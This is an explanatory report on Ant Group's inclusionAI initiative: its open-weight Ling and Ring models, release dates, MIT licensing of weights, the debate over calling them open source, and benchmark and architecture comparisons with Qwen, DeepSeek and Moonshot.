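# Ant Group's inclusionAI: open-weight releases and model licensing

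## What is inclusionAI, and why did Ant Group start publishing its models?

inclusionAI is the name under which Ant Group, the Chinese company that runs the payment app Alipay, publishes its artificial intelligence models. Ant began the initiative in February 2025. Eight months later it released Ling-1T, a language model with a trillion parameters, and let anyone download it free of charge. More models have followed through 2026.

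inclusionAI is not a company. Richard Bian is the product and growth lead of Ant Ling, the team that builds the main models. He described inclusionAI as an internal initiative when he spoke in November 2025 to Interconnects, the newsletter of the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. To outsiders it is mostly an account on Hugging Face, a website where AI developers share models. There inclusionAI presents itself as Ant's set of open-source projects aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

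### Ant Group and Alibaba

The e-commerce company Alibaba set up Alipay in 2004 because its shopping sites had no payment system. Alipay held the buyer's money until the goods arrived. Ant grew out of Alipay and now also works in consumer lending, investment, insurance and health care. Its health app, AQ, had passed 100 million users by February 2026, according to The Standard's *Ant Group logs record 35 billion yuan in RD in 2025* (2026).

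Alibaba owns a large part of Ant. In its results for April to June 2026, it classifies Ant as an "equity method investee", meaning a company it can influence but does not control. Alibaba therefore reports its share of Ant's profit but does not count Ant's sales as its own. It reports that share one quarter late, so the 1.56 billion yuan in those results is its share of Ant's profit from January to March. Bloomberg's *Jack Ma-Backed Ant’s Profit Fell 91% on AI Spending, Fair Value* (2026) puts the stake at a third, which would make Ant's total profit for that quarter about 4.7 billion yuan.

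Alibaba and Ant still depend on each other. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) identifies Alipay as a wholly owned subsidiary of Ant, and lists Alibaba's reliance on Alipay for payments and possible conflicts of interest with Ant among its business risks. Alibaba also makes Qwen, a family of models that competes with Ant's.

Accounts differ on when Ant separated from Alibaba. Bian told Interconnects that Ant has been a separate company since 2020. Casey Hall of Reuters wrote in 2023 that Alibaba had spun Ant off 12 years earlier, which puts the split around 2011. Bian may have been thinking of other events in 2020, when the company took its present name and prepared a record share sale that Chinese regulators stopped two days before it was due.

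### Weights, experts and parameters

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the numbers. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model on their own machines, or train it further to change how it behaves, without the maker's knowledge. With most commercial AI, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and customers send in text and get text back through an API, a paid or free connection to those computers.

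An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its maker also publishes the training data and code. Ant, like most labs, calls such models "open source". Bian told Interconnects that people from the open-source software world objected to this in 2024, but that by 2025 every lab used the phrase and nobody complained. He grants that the critics had a point, since outsiders can hardly contribute to a finished model. But he compares this to the Linux kernel, the innermost part of the operating system. Anyone can in theory contribute to the kernel, but he guesses that fewer than a thousand people do, and everybody else builds around it.

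Ling-1T is a mixture-of-experts model. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. An ordinary ("dense") model uses every weight in every layer to process each token. In a mixture of experts, many of the layers contain a large set of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores them separately for each token, so different tokens may go to quite different experts. Only the few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores.

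This is why such models are listed with two sizes. Total parameters are all the weights, and active parameters are the ones used to process any one token. Ling-1T has 1 trillion total parameters and about 50 billion active ones, or 5%, so it needs roughly a twentieth of the arithmetic per token that a dense model of the same size would need. It still needs memory for all trillion weights, about a terabyte at one byte each, because the router may select any expert.

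Later models have kept a similar share of their parameters active. TechNode's *Ant Group launches Ling-3.1-flash with 560 billion parameters* (2026) puts the model's active parameters at about 25 billion, or 4.5%. Ziqi Liu, a research lead on the Ling team, told Interconnects that lowering the active share had consistently produced gains in the team's experiments.

At the launch of Ling-1T in October 2025, Ant Group (2025) sorted its models into three main families. Ling models are general language models. Ring models are Ling models trained further to reason at length before they answer. Ming models take in images, audio and video as well as text. The families now overlap. TechNode's *Ant releases Ling-3.2-air multimodal model under MIT license* (2026) describes a Ling model that processes images and video.

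### How the initiative began

Ant had language models before it had inclusionAI. An earlier model called Bailing ran assistants inside Alipay, and Ant still uses that name for the Ling family. When Bian speaks of going from nothing to a trillion parameters in eight months, he is counting from the start of inclusionAI, not from Ant's first work on language models. That start date looks sound, since Lambert searched for the earliest public trace of inclusionAI and found a change to a code repository from February 2025.

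Ant's chief technology officer, He Zhengyu, was behind it. Before joining Ant in 2018, He Zhengyu led gVisor, an open-source Google project that isolates programs from the machine they run on, according to TMTPost's *Ant Group Unveils World’s Latest Trillion-Parameter Open-Source Language Model*. The job at Ant grew to include the company's open-source strategy and the Ling team.

Bian told Interconnects that the chief technology officer drove the initiative directly. It brought together people who had built financial models, researchers from Ant Research (the company's lab for subjects such as graph learning and reinforcement learning) and user-experience specialists who were to look for the next widely used application. Some of them moved desks, but mainly their reporting lines changed. They were to work only on this initiative. Bian also admits that some people inside the company were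 sceptical at first.

Bian came from Ant's open-source office, which he had spent four years building from what he calls a one-liner in the technical strategy into a team of eight. The office looked after infrastructure software. The best-known example is Kata Containers, which gives each packaged program its own lightweight virtual machine so that programs on a shared server cannot interfere with one another. Kata's core team joined Ant in 2019, and Ant Group (2025) wrote in an article for the OpenInfra Foundation that its financial systems depend on the software.

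The documented link between that office and inclusionAI is that the same executive oversaw both and Bian moved from one to the other. More than 300 developers work on Kata, and Ant uses the software they improve. But publishing weights brings Ant much less help of that kind because, by Bian's account, few people can work on a model. Ant's history with open-source software helps explain why publishing came naturally to the people in charge, but not what they expected to gain from it.

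### Why build, and why publish?

Ant's reasons for building large models and its reasons for publishing them are easy to run together, and Bian often does so.

Bian first cites DeepSeek, the Chinese lab that published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with a description of how it had trained the model. He told Interconnects that DeepSeek inspired inclusionAI by showing that frontier AI was probably "not an exclusive game for only the richest people". Ant wanted a similar lab, with a dedicated staff and AGI as its goal.

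Bian's account has good support from other evidence. The initiative started within weeks of R1, and Lambert saw DeepSeek's design in the architecture of the first Ling model. Ant's engineers also learned directly from what DeepSeek had published, before Ant had much of its own to share. Chen Liang, who worked on training with 8-bit numbers (which take less memory than the usual 16-bit ones), said the team tried DeepSeek's recipe and found it sometimes slower than ordinary training, because converting numbers between formats cancelled out the speed gain. The team then merged some of the conversions with neighbouring steps to recover the lost time.

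The most obvious reason is commercial. Ant has payment, insurance and technical services to support, and Bian says their success over the next five to ten years depends on mastering the fundamentals of AI. Ant's spending is consistent with this. Ant Group (2026) reported a record 35.03 billion yuan ($5.17 billion) of research and development in 2025, about 50% more than the year before. That sum also covers payment and health services, so it is only an upper limit on what Ant spent on the models. The commercial need explains why Ant would build models but not why it would publish them, since a company could meet the same need with unreleased weights.

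Bian's most direct answer about why Ant publishes its models concerned its late start. He doubts that openness was much of a choice. He said the leaders in AI are not the most open players, and compared them to the poker player with the most chips, who can follow their own strategy. A latecomer does best to follow the right direction, make few mistakes and "stay open". This suggests a reason for publishing models, but only loosely, because Bian then explained staying open as keeping an open mind about what others are doing, which is different from releasing the weights of a trillion-parameter model.

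Bian came closer to an argument later in the Interconnects interview, when he said that people mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma, two standard games in game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so two sensible players end up betraying each other. In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best to hunt whichever animal the other is hunting, so cooperation can last, but only while each expects it of the other. Bian complained that some AI companies act as though one side's win must be the other's loss.

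If Bian is right about the game, publishing makes sense for Ant as long as enough other labs publish too, and makes less sense if they stop. This follows from his comparison, though he did not draw the conclusion himself.

Ant's stated mission is another possible reason. Bian said that inclusionAI sees AGI as a shared milestone for humanity and not as a privileged asset. He Zhengyu, Ant Group's chief technology officer, made a similar point in the company's announcement of Ling-1T. He said that AGI "should be a public good" and called the release of Ling-1T and a preview of its reasoning counterpart, Ring-1T, a key step in the company's commitment to open advancement. This theme is older than the lab. Ant has long described its financial business as equal access for consumers and small firms, and it was already running a technology conference called Inclusion before inclusionAI existed. It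 is hard to tell whether the mission influenced the decision to publish, since a company with purely commercial reasons could issue the same statement.

Lambert offers a commercial reason that nobody from Ant gave. In his introduction to the interview, he wrote that Chinese labs realise Western companies probably won't pay for their services, which leaves open models as "their only open door to meaningful adoption and influence". A Western firm that would hesitate to send its data to a server in China can download the weights and run them on its own servers. The explanation is plausible, and it accounts for why so many Chinese labs with different owners and slogans publish their models, which the mission statement does not. It is still an inference, since Lambert was writing about Chinese labs in general and cited no internal document or decision from Ant.

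Some of what Bian said fits the explanation that Ant publishes its models because Western customers would refuse to pay. He said he worried that people greet each release as yet another big open model from China and then ask what to do with it. He also noted that developers can now switch between models with very little effort, and his new team of seven or eight people was there to find out what the models are good for. These concerns show that he wanted users, but they don't show that customers' refusal to pay was Ant's reason for publishing.

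Ant makes its money mainly from payments and finance, so it probably loses less in sales by giving a model away than a company that mainly sells access to models would. It has to pay for training whether or not it releases the model. Bloomberg reported that Ant's profit for July to September 2025 fell by 91% as spending on AI and health care rose and some of its investments lost value.

Named Ant officials have cited DeepSeek's example, the needs of Ant's own businesses, the company's late start and its mission as motives. The search for Western users is an outsider's interpretation. The needs of Ant's businesses do far more to explain why it builds models than why it publishes them.

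Bian also did not promise that Ant would keep publishing its models. "We'll stay open for as long as we can," he said near the end of the interview, without naming what might stop it. He had said that people senior to him made the decision to start, and they would presumably make any decision to stop. Stopping would affect only future models, because Ant cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded. Ant was still publishing a year later. On 24 November 2026, it released the weights of Ling-3.2-air under the permissive MIT License, TechNode reported.

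## What does Ant release, when, and what does the licence allow?

Since early 2025 Ant has published the weights of nearly all its main language models, some on the day it launched them and others about two weeks later. It usually uses the MIT License, a short software licence that lets people do almost anything with what they download.

In the table below, B stands for billion and T for trillion, and a dash marks an unknown date or licence.

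| Model | Total / active parameters | Launch or API access | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Lite | 16.8B / 2.75B | – | spring 2025 | MIT |
| Ling-Plus | 290B / 28.8B | – | spring 2025 | MIT |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 16.8B / 2.75B | – | mid-2025 | MIT |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 16B / 1.4B | – | September 2025 | MIT |
| Ling-flash-2.0 | 100B / 6B | – | September 2025 | MIT |
| Ling-1T, Ring-1T | 1T / 50B | autumn 2025 | autumn 2025 | MIT |
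| Ling-2.5-1T, Ring-2.5-1T | 1T / 63B | February 2026 | February 2026 | MIT |
| Ling-2.6-flash | 104B / 7.4B | earlier, as "Elephant" | by 29 April 2026 | MIT |
| Ling-2.6-1T, Ring-2.6-1T | 1T / about 63B | first half of 2026 | by June 2026 | MIT (Ling) |
| Ling-3.0-flash | 124B / 5.1B | about 23 July 2026 | 7 August 2026 | MIT |
| Ling-3.0-tiny | 7.9B / 1.3B | August 2026 | 11 August 2026 | MIT |
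| Ling-3.1-flash | 560B / 25B | 30 September 2026 | 15 October 2026 | – |
| Ling-3.2-flash | 560B / 25B | 5 November 2026 | none reported by early December | – |
| Ling-3.2-air | 124B / 5.5B | 24 November 2026 | 24 November 2026 | MIT |

Ant Group has said that it unveiled the Ling 2.0 series in October 2025, but inclusionAI logged a base model from the series on 17 September. Ant is probably counting from Ling-1T, the flagship. According to NVIDIA's developer guide, *Ling 2.0*, all the models in the series share one architecture.

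Every trillion-parameter model in the table belongs to the 2.x series. As of early December 2026, the largest 3.x models have 560 billion parameters. Ant at first presented the smaller size as an advance. In the model card for Ling-3.0-flash (the page that describes the model on Hugging Face), inclusionAI said it had about 12% of the total parameters of the previous flagship, Ring-2.6-1T, and matched or beat it on key benchmarks. Sizes have since risen again, and the two latest "flash" models have more than five times as many parameters as a 2025 "flash" model, which had about 100 billion.

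Few people have the hardware to run the largest models. inclusionAI's instructions for Ling-1T spread it over four servers with eight GPUs each (GPUs are the processors that do most AI work). For its successor, inclusionAI's *Ling-2.6-1T* gives an example with eight GPUs in total. Ant also publishes compressed versions, which store each weight with fewer bits and lose a little accuracy. TechNode's *Ant Group open-sources 560-billion-parameter Ling-3.1-flash AI model* (2026) describes one that cuts the memory for the weights from about 534 gigabytes to 292, so the model can run on four GPUs instead of eight. inclusionAI has also run the much smaller Ling-3.0-tiny on a MacBook, where it needed a little over 8 gigabytes of memory.

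### The gap between the API and the weights

Ant launched Ling-2.5-1T in February 2026 and published its weights the same day. The model card, inclusionAI's *Ling-2.5-1T, Inclusive Intelligence, Instant Impact*, still had "coming soon" in place of a link to try the model online.

Ant then began to offer models through an API before releasing their weights. Ling-2.6-flash first appeared anonymously, as a "stealth" model called Elephant. In *The Elephant is Out of the Bag*, Darko from Kilo recounts that users of the coding tool Kilo tried it on programming and long documents while people on social media guessed who had built it. A test like this shows a company what developers think of a model when they don't know it comes from a Chinese payments group. Ant had released the weights by 29 April, when CnTechPost's *Ant Group open-sources Ling-2.6-flash, targeting agent workflows* (2026) reported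 the release.

Ant launched Ling-3.1-flash on 30 September with a two-week free trial, and TechNode reported at the time that the weights would follow the trial. Ant released them on 15 October, 15 days after the launch, according to *蚂蚁百灵正式开源Ling-3.1-flash* (杨, 2026). During the trial the model could take in only 256,000 tokens at once, although Ant had designed it for a million.

The dates for Ling-3.0-flash are less certain. Enterprise DNA, which catalogues AI models, first saw it on 23 July on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. DoNews' *蚂蚁集团开源百灵新模型Ling-3.0-flash* (2026), a news item labelled as AI-written, dates the release of the weights to 7 August, which again gives a gap of 15 days. But Vercel's *Ling 3.0 Flash is now available on AI Gateway*, an undated notice from a cloud company, offered the model free "for the next three weeks, through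 August 3rd", which would mean a start around 13 July and a gap of about 25 days.

Ant planned a shorter wait before open-sourcing a finance-tuned version of the same model. TechNode's *Ant Group launches finance-tuned Ling model, plans to open-source it next week* (2026), published on 28 August, reported that Ant planned to do so the following week.

Ant plausibly uses these weeks to find faults while many people are using the model and to prepare versions for different machines. A second announcement also brings more attention. Ant is unlikely to be using the time to earn money, since it has given access away for much of it.

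Ling-3.2-flash does not fit the pattern so far. TechNode's *Ant launches Ling-3.2-flash multimodal model with million-token context* (2026) reported the launch on 5 November, again with two weeks of free access, but mentioned no plan to publish the weights. The free period ended around 19 November, and by early December there was still no report of a release of the weights. Ant Ling's *Changelog*, the company's record of its API launches, doesn't mention one either, but this is weak evidence because it also omits Ling-3.1-flash, whose weights Ant did publish.

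Meanwhile, IT之家's *蚂蚁Ling-3.2-air模型发布并开源* (2026) reported that Ant launched the much smaller Ling-3.2-air and published its weights on the same day. Ant may be starting to keep the larger model for the API and give away the smaller one, as some of its competitors have done, or the larger model's weights may simply be delayed. A month's wait for one model is not enough evidence to tell which.

### How the MIT License applies to weights

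The licence is a few sentences long. inclusionAI's *MIT License* (2025), which comes with one of its early coding models, gives anyone who obtains the software free permission to use, copy, change, publish and sell it, and to pass on the same rights under other terms. A company can therefore train Ling-1T further on its own documents, rename the result, and sell it without publishing its changes.

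In return, anyone who passes on the software must include the copyright notice and the licence text in "all copies or substantial portions" of it. A company that runs the model on its own servers and sends customers only the answers doesn't pass on a copy, so this requirement doesn't apply. It is less clear what counts as a substantial portion of a model after further training has changed most of its weights. Developers tend to keep the notice. *Ling 3.0 tiny ONNX*, a third-party conversion of Ant's smallest 3.x model for web browsers, keeps the MIT License and credits inclusionAI.

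The MIT License has no list of forbidden uses. Meta's Llama licence, by contrast, binds users to a policy that prohibits uses such as weapons development. Using Ling to commit a crime is still illegal, but it does not breach the licence. The licence also does not forbid training a rival model on Ling's outputs, a restriction many companies include in their API terms.

The last part is a disclaimer, under which the supplier provides the software "as is", promises nothing about its quality, and accepts no liability for damage. Under the standard text, the supplier also doesn't promise that the software is free of infringement. This matters more for a language model than for most software, because the model was trained on other people's writing. If a court found that Ant had trained on a publisher's books unlawfully, a business using Ling could not claim compensation under the licence.

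### Does the licence cover the weights at all?

Ant's wording leaves some doubt about whether the licence covers the model weights. In the card for Ling-1T, inclusionAI puts "this code repository" under the MIT License and does not mention the weights. It uses the same phrase in the card for Ling-2.6-1T. DeepSeek used to license code and weights separately. When it released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, it put the code under the MIT License and the weights under a separate licence with restrictions on use. A month later it released R1 with a statement that the MIT License covered both.

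Ant's licence probably covers the weights as well as the code. On Hugging Face, both are in the same repository, and Ant's model cards give no second licence. For the base version of Ling-2.6-flash, inclusionAI wrote that "this model" is under the MIT License. inclusionAI's *Ling-2.6-1T-base* also carries an MIT label for the trillion-parameter base model. Ant would find it hard to argue later that the licence excludes the weights.

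More fundamentally, it is unclear whether anyone owns the weights. A copyright licence permits what copyright would otherwise forbid, and US copyright protects only works with a human author. People choose a model's design and training data, but an algorithm sets its trillion weights. One can argue that the human choices are enough for copyright, or that the weights are the output of a mechanical process and belong to nobody. Europe's separate database right might protect the weights even if copyright does not.

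Whether model weights can be copyrighted hardly matters to someone using Ling, because the licence grants any permission that copyright would require. It matters more to the company that publishes the weights, which without copyright would have to enforce the notice requirement as a contract, if it could enforce it at all. Ant's licence file names inclusionAI as the copyright holder, though inclusionAI is not a company.

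Patents are a more practical worry. The MIT License does not mention them, although methods for training or running a model can be patented whether or not copyright covers the weights. Many lawyers think that permission to "use" and "sell" software implies permission under the supplier's patents, but a cautious company would prefer an explicit patent licence.

### Apache 2.0 and the terms of Ant's rivals

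The Apache License 2.0 allows commercial use and changes. Each contributor expressly grants users a licence to any of the contributor's patents that their contribution would infringe. A user who sues over patents in the software loses that grant. Anyone who passes on changed files must mark them as changed.

inclusionAI uses Apache 2.0 for some projects outside the Ling family. Examples are AReaL, its software for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers), and LLaDA2.0, a set of language models that fill in many words of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. The difference in licence gives users of AReaL firmer protection against patent claims than users of Ling have.

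Ant's main rivals chose similar terms for their best-known open models of 2025:

- **DeepSeek** released R1 under the MIT License in January, with express permission to train other models on its output.
- **Alibaba** put the open models of its Qwen3 family under Apache 2.0 in April. It had been stricter before. For the largest open model of Qwen2.5, in 2024, companies whose products had more than 100 million monthly users needed separate permission.
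- **Moonshot AI**, a Beijing start-up, released its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July under an altered MIT License. A company whose product has more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K2" in it.

These companies have changed their terms from one model to the next, so a 2025 licence doesn't reliably show what a 2026 model allows. By choosing the plain MIT License, Ant lets a company as large as itself build Ling into an app with hundreds of millions of users without showing them its name. Moonshot's condition would have prevented that, but would have made no difference to most smaller companies.

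### What Ant keeps back

Ant describes its training methods in some detail but says little about its training data, and doesn't identify the books, websites or code it came from. inclusionAI reported training Ling-1T on more than 20 trillion tokens, and said that reasoning-rich material made up over 40% of the data in the later stages. It also explained how it used 8-bit numbers to speed up training and how it rewarded the model sentence by sentence. For Ling-2.5-1T, the total rose to 29 trillion tokens.

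The European Open Source AI Index, a database that records which parts of an AI model its maker has released, makes the same distinction. Its entry for the 2.5 pair, *Ling*, lists the pretraining datasets as undisclosed and the fine-tuning datasets as published on Hugging Face. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning then uses far less data to teach it to follow instructions or to reason. So Ant has released the smaller, later part of the training data and withheld the pretraining data, which is the source of most of the model's knowledge.

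Ant publishes some things that many labs hold back, including base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions and which researchers often prefer as a starting point. A post on Ant Ling's blog dated 21 August 2026 discusses the release of base models for the 3.0 series together with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Researchers can use checkpoints to study when a model picks up an ability, even if they can't see the text it learned from.

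The card for Ling-3.0-tiny also links to a public summary of the model's training content. inclusionAI does not explain there why it wrote one, but the European Union's AI Act requires such summaries from makers of general-purpose models, including open ones. These summaries describe the sources in broad terms, without enough detail for anyone to repeat the training.

### Is this open source?

Critics object that Ant has no right to call such models "open source". Source code is what programmers read and write, and anyone can build the finished program from it. Weights are more like the finished program. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a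 substantially equivalent system. It does not require the data itself. Judging by the index entry, Ling-2.5-1T would not meet this definition, because Ant has not disclosed what data it was pretrained on.

Richard Bian's comparison with the Linux kernel is a fair reply to the complaint that outsiders cannot contribute to a finished model, but it does not address the complaint about the source. A student can download the kernel's source, change a line and build a working kernel, but nobody outside Ant can rebuild Ling-2.5-1T, even with enough skill and GPUs, because they don't know what was used to make it.

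A better defence of Ant's usage rests on a long-standing definition of source code as the form of a program that people prefer to work with when they change it. People who want to change a language model almost always start from the weights and train a little further, because training it again from the beginning would cost millions of dollars. Ant's own engineers make Ring models from Ling models this way. The weights are therefore the useful form for a company that wants to adapt Ling to its own business, but they are much less useful to someone who wants to know whether the model saw a test's answers during training or learned from a particular author's novels.

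Bian also brought up two projects of the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that supports development of the Linux kernel. One of them, the Model Openness Framework, sorts models into three classes instead of simply calling them open or closed. The lowest class requires the weights and basic documentation, the middle one adds the code for training and testing, and the highest adds the training data and intermediate checkpoints. Ling cannot reach the highest class unless Ant publishes its pretraining data.

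The other project, OpenMDW, is a permissive licence for AI models. It covers weights, code, data and documentation, and deals with patents and database rights as well as copyright. If Ant adopted it for Ling, users would no longer have to wonder whether "this code repository" includes the weights or whether Ant might assert a patent. Ant still wouldn't have to disclose its training data, because OpenMDW applies only to what a company chooses to release.

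## How does Ant compete with Qwen and DeepSeek?

Ant's rivals publish strong models on terms about as generous as its own, so few people would choose Ling for its licence alone. Ant also started later than DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, which had both been publishing models since 2023 and had large followings before inclusionAI existed. Ant used DeepSeek as the template for its research lab. Both labs grew out of financial businesses, DeepSeek from a hedge fund and inclusionAI from a payments company, so neither needed its models to make money at the start.

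### Ant and Alibaba

Alibaba owns about a third of Ant, so it has an interest in both Ling and Qwen. The companies have not publicly announced any agreement on who should build what, and their products show little sign of one. Both make general language models in small and very large sizes, and both now aim at agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser. Alibaba pays for part of this duplication, since every three yuan Ant spends on models reduces Alibaba's share of Ant's profit by roughly one yuan.

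Ant and Alibaba also cooperate. Ant posts its weights on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site, and recommends Ling-3.0-flash for use in Qwen Code, Alibaba's programming tool. In January 2026 Alibaba connected its Qwen app to Alipay so people could pay for orders in the chat. The companies differ most in where they apply their models. Alibaba rents out Qwen through its cloud business and builds it into shopping, while Ant concentrates on finance and health.

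### What Ant claimed in 2025

Ant's first claim was about cost. In March 2025, its Ling Team published *Every FLOP Counts*, a technical report on Ling-Lite and Ling-Plus. The team compared Ling-Plus with the 2024 models DeepSeek-V2.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, and conceded that DeepSeek's newer V3 was better. It stressed that it had trained a 290-billion-parameter model without relying on the best chips, which were scarce.

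The team used five kinds of chip, identified only by letter. Device D, the fastest, has the same peak speed as Nvidia's H100 and cost 27.5 yuan an hour. Training on a trillion tokens would cost about 6.35 million yuan on device D and about 5.08 million (roughly $700,000) on a system of slower chips, or 20% less. Ling-Plus was trained on 9 trillion tokens, so the whole run would cost about 57 million yuan on device D and about 46 million on the slower chips. These figures cover only chip rental. By the team's figures, device A is the only slower chip that offers more peak computation per yuan than device D, and it was also the easiest to get.

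DeepSeek's more efficient training saved at least as much as Ant's change of chips. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 180,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips for each trillion tokens. Ant's price for device D implies about 231,000 hours on a chip with the same peak speed, even though Ant's model has fewer active parameters. Ant's achievement was to make training work across different machines. The team found that small rounding differences between chips build up over a long run and can noticeably change the result.

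By October 2025, Ant was competing on accuracy for a given amount of output. In *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the Ling Team presented Ling-1T as a new "Pareto frontier", meaning that no rival it tested was more accurate while also using fewer output tokens. The rivals included DeepSeek-V3.1, Moonshot's Kimi K2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 that answers without long reasoning. On the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, Ant reported that Ling-1T scored 70.42% with a little over 4,000 output tokens per problem, while Gemini scored 70.10% with more than 5,000.

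That year's AIME had 30 problems, so the difference in accuracy amounts to a tenth of a problem. The saving of about a fifth in tokens was more substantial. But models that reasoned at length were already scoring above 90% on the same exam, and Ant soon adopted this approach too. Ling-3.0-flash, which has an eighth of Ling-1T's parameters, scored 93.2% on the 2026 exam with reasoning switched on.

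### How the models score now

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. It switched to version 5, which is harder, on 27 October 2026, so scores from before that date are not comparable with later ones.

| Model | Score | Index version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 | 4 | August 2026 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 52 | 4 | August 2026 |
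| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 50 | 4.1 | summer 2026 |
| Ling-3.0-tiny | 23 | 4 | August 2026 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 41 | 4 | October 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 5 | October 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 32 | 5 | October 2026 |

The score for Ling-3.1-flash comes from 凤凰网科技's *蚂蚁百灵开源Ling-3.1-flash* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called Qwen 3.8 27B "truly astonishing" for coming within a point of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters. Qwen also scored 11 points higher than Ling-3.1-flash with a twentieth as many parameters, though some of that gap may come from harder questions, because Artificial Analysis changed several of the tests within version 4 between the summer and late October.

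A Ling score on version 5 would settle the question, but none is available. Artificial Analysis' undated page on Ant's models, *InclusionAI*, uses version 5 but lists Ling-3.0 and Ling-3.1 without scores and omits Ling-3.2. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released, 12 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. The best models with published weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, were 26 points behind.

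Vals AI, another testing company, did rank a Ling model. Vals AI's *Ling 3.0 Flash* gives the model a combined score of 37.94% and appears to rank it 40th of 44 models. Those 44 are probably strong models, because Ling 3.0 Flash did better on some individual tests that included more models, ranking 37th of 134 on one. It came last on two other tests.

Ordinary users' preferences also favour Ant's rivals. On Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, Alibaba's qwen3.8-max ranked sixth in August, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). It was ten points behind the leader, a gap within the margin of error. Moonshot's kimi-k3-max ranked fourteenth. The best-placed Chinese models that IT之家 picked out were all from Alibaba and Moonshot, none from Ant or DeepSeek.

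Ant's own comparisons are much more favorable to its models. 王 (2026), in *黄仁勋力挺开源同一天，蚂蚁百灵扔出124B“执行模型”*, reported that Ling-3.0-flash came first on 15 of 34 measures and second on the other 19, and that its average tied with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The same article ranks it third on a search test, so the count cannot be quite right. Ant also proposed dividing a model's average score by its number of active parameters, and Ling-3.0-flash led on that ratio. But the ratio favors small models almost regardless of ability. Using the scores in the table, Ling-3.0-tiny would get 17.7 and the far more capable Ling-3.1-flash would get 1.6.

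The gains Ant reported for Ling-3.2-air in November also need careful interpretation. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, IT之家 reported a rise from 26.40 to 58.28 over Ling-3.0-flash-VL, an earlier model that takes images. But Ant had already reported 56.6 for the text-only Ling-3.0-flash in July, so most of the rise looks like the image model catching up with the text-only model.

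Ling-3.2-air's other results include three tests from version 5 of the index. On AutomationBench-AA, which tests multi-step work in business software, it scored 61%, against 78% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the leader in October. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, it scored 16% against the leader's 33%. On AA-Briefcase, a test of professional knowledge work, it had an Elo rating (a scale borrowed from chess) of 1340, against 1812 for the leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5. These results are respectable for a model with 5.5 billion active parameters, but well below the leaders' scores.

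### What Ant takes from its rivals

Ant builds partly on its competitors' published designs. For Ling 2.0, it adapted DeepSeek-V3's method of spreading work evenly among a model's experts. Without balancing, a router tends to overuse a few experts, and the others learn little. Earlier designs penalised uneven use during training, which can interfere with learning to predict text. DeepSeek instead adds a bonus to each expert's router score, raising it slightly when the expert gets too few tokens and lowering it when the expert gets too many. Ant's version also subtracts the average adjustment each time, which keeps the bonuses centred on zero.

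Like DeepSeek-V3, Ling 2.0 also uses multi-token prediction, which trains the model to predict a further token as well as the next one. The Ling Team gave this extra task a weight of 0.1 and found that it improved coding and mathematics performance at every model size.

Ant borrows more visibly from other labs in the 3.0 models. According to Vercel, Ling-3.0-flash has five layers of Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention for every layer of DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention. Ling-3.0-tiny alternates the same two kinds. Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to the earlier ones. Moonshot's layers condense everything read so far into a fixed-size summary, so memory use and the work for each new token do not grow with the length of the text. DeepSeek's layers look back at every earlier token, which preserves exact recall, but they store a compressed record of each, so they need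 much less memory than ordinary attention.

Moonshot's published design used three Moonshot layers for every DeepSeek layer. Ant uses a higher proportion of Moonshot's layers, which need less compute. This suits agents, which repeatedly process long histories of their own work.

Ant has also done its own research. In *Every Activation Boosted*, the Ling Team reported training more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters to find out which mixture-of-experts designs use computing power most efficiently. A dense model needed more computation to match the performance of models that used a smaller share of their experts for each token, and choosing 8 to 12 experts per token worked best. Ling 2.0 therefore uses 8 of 256 experts, plus one that is always on, and the team estimated that a dense model would need about seven times as much computation to match it. Ling-3.0-flash uses an even smaller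 share, 8 of 512. Because Ant published these results, DeepSeek and Moonshot can use them too.

### Price and token use

Customers pay by the token, and an agent may resend its whole history to the model at each step. In the spring 2026 model card *Ling-2.6-flash*, inclusionAI questioned whether everyday agent work needs long reasoning. CnTechPost reported that businesses were given the same pitch, that low token use would cut their costs. This was a sensible way for a latecomer to compete, since customers might accept a slightly weaker model that is much cheaper to run.

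The newer models fit that pitch less well. They reason by default, and Ant's smallest 3.0 model generated 210 million output tokens in Artificial Analysis's tests, according to *Ling 3.0 Tiny Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. DeepSeek V4 Flash used the same number and scored more than twice as high. The typical model in DeepSeek's class used 62 million.

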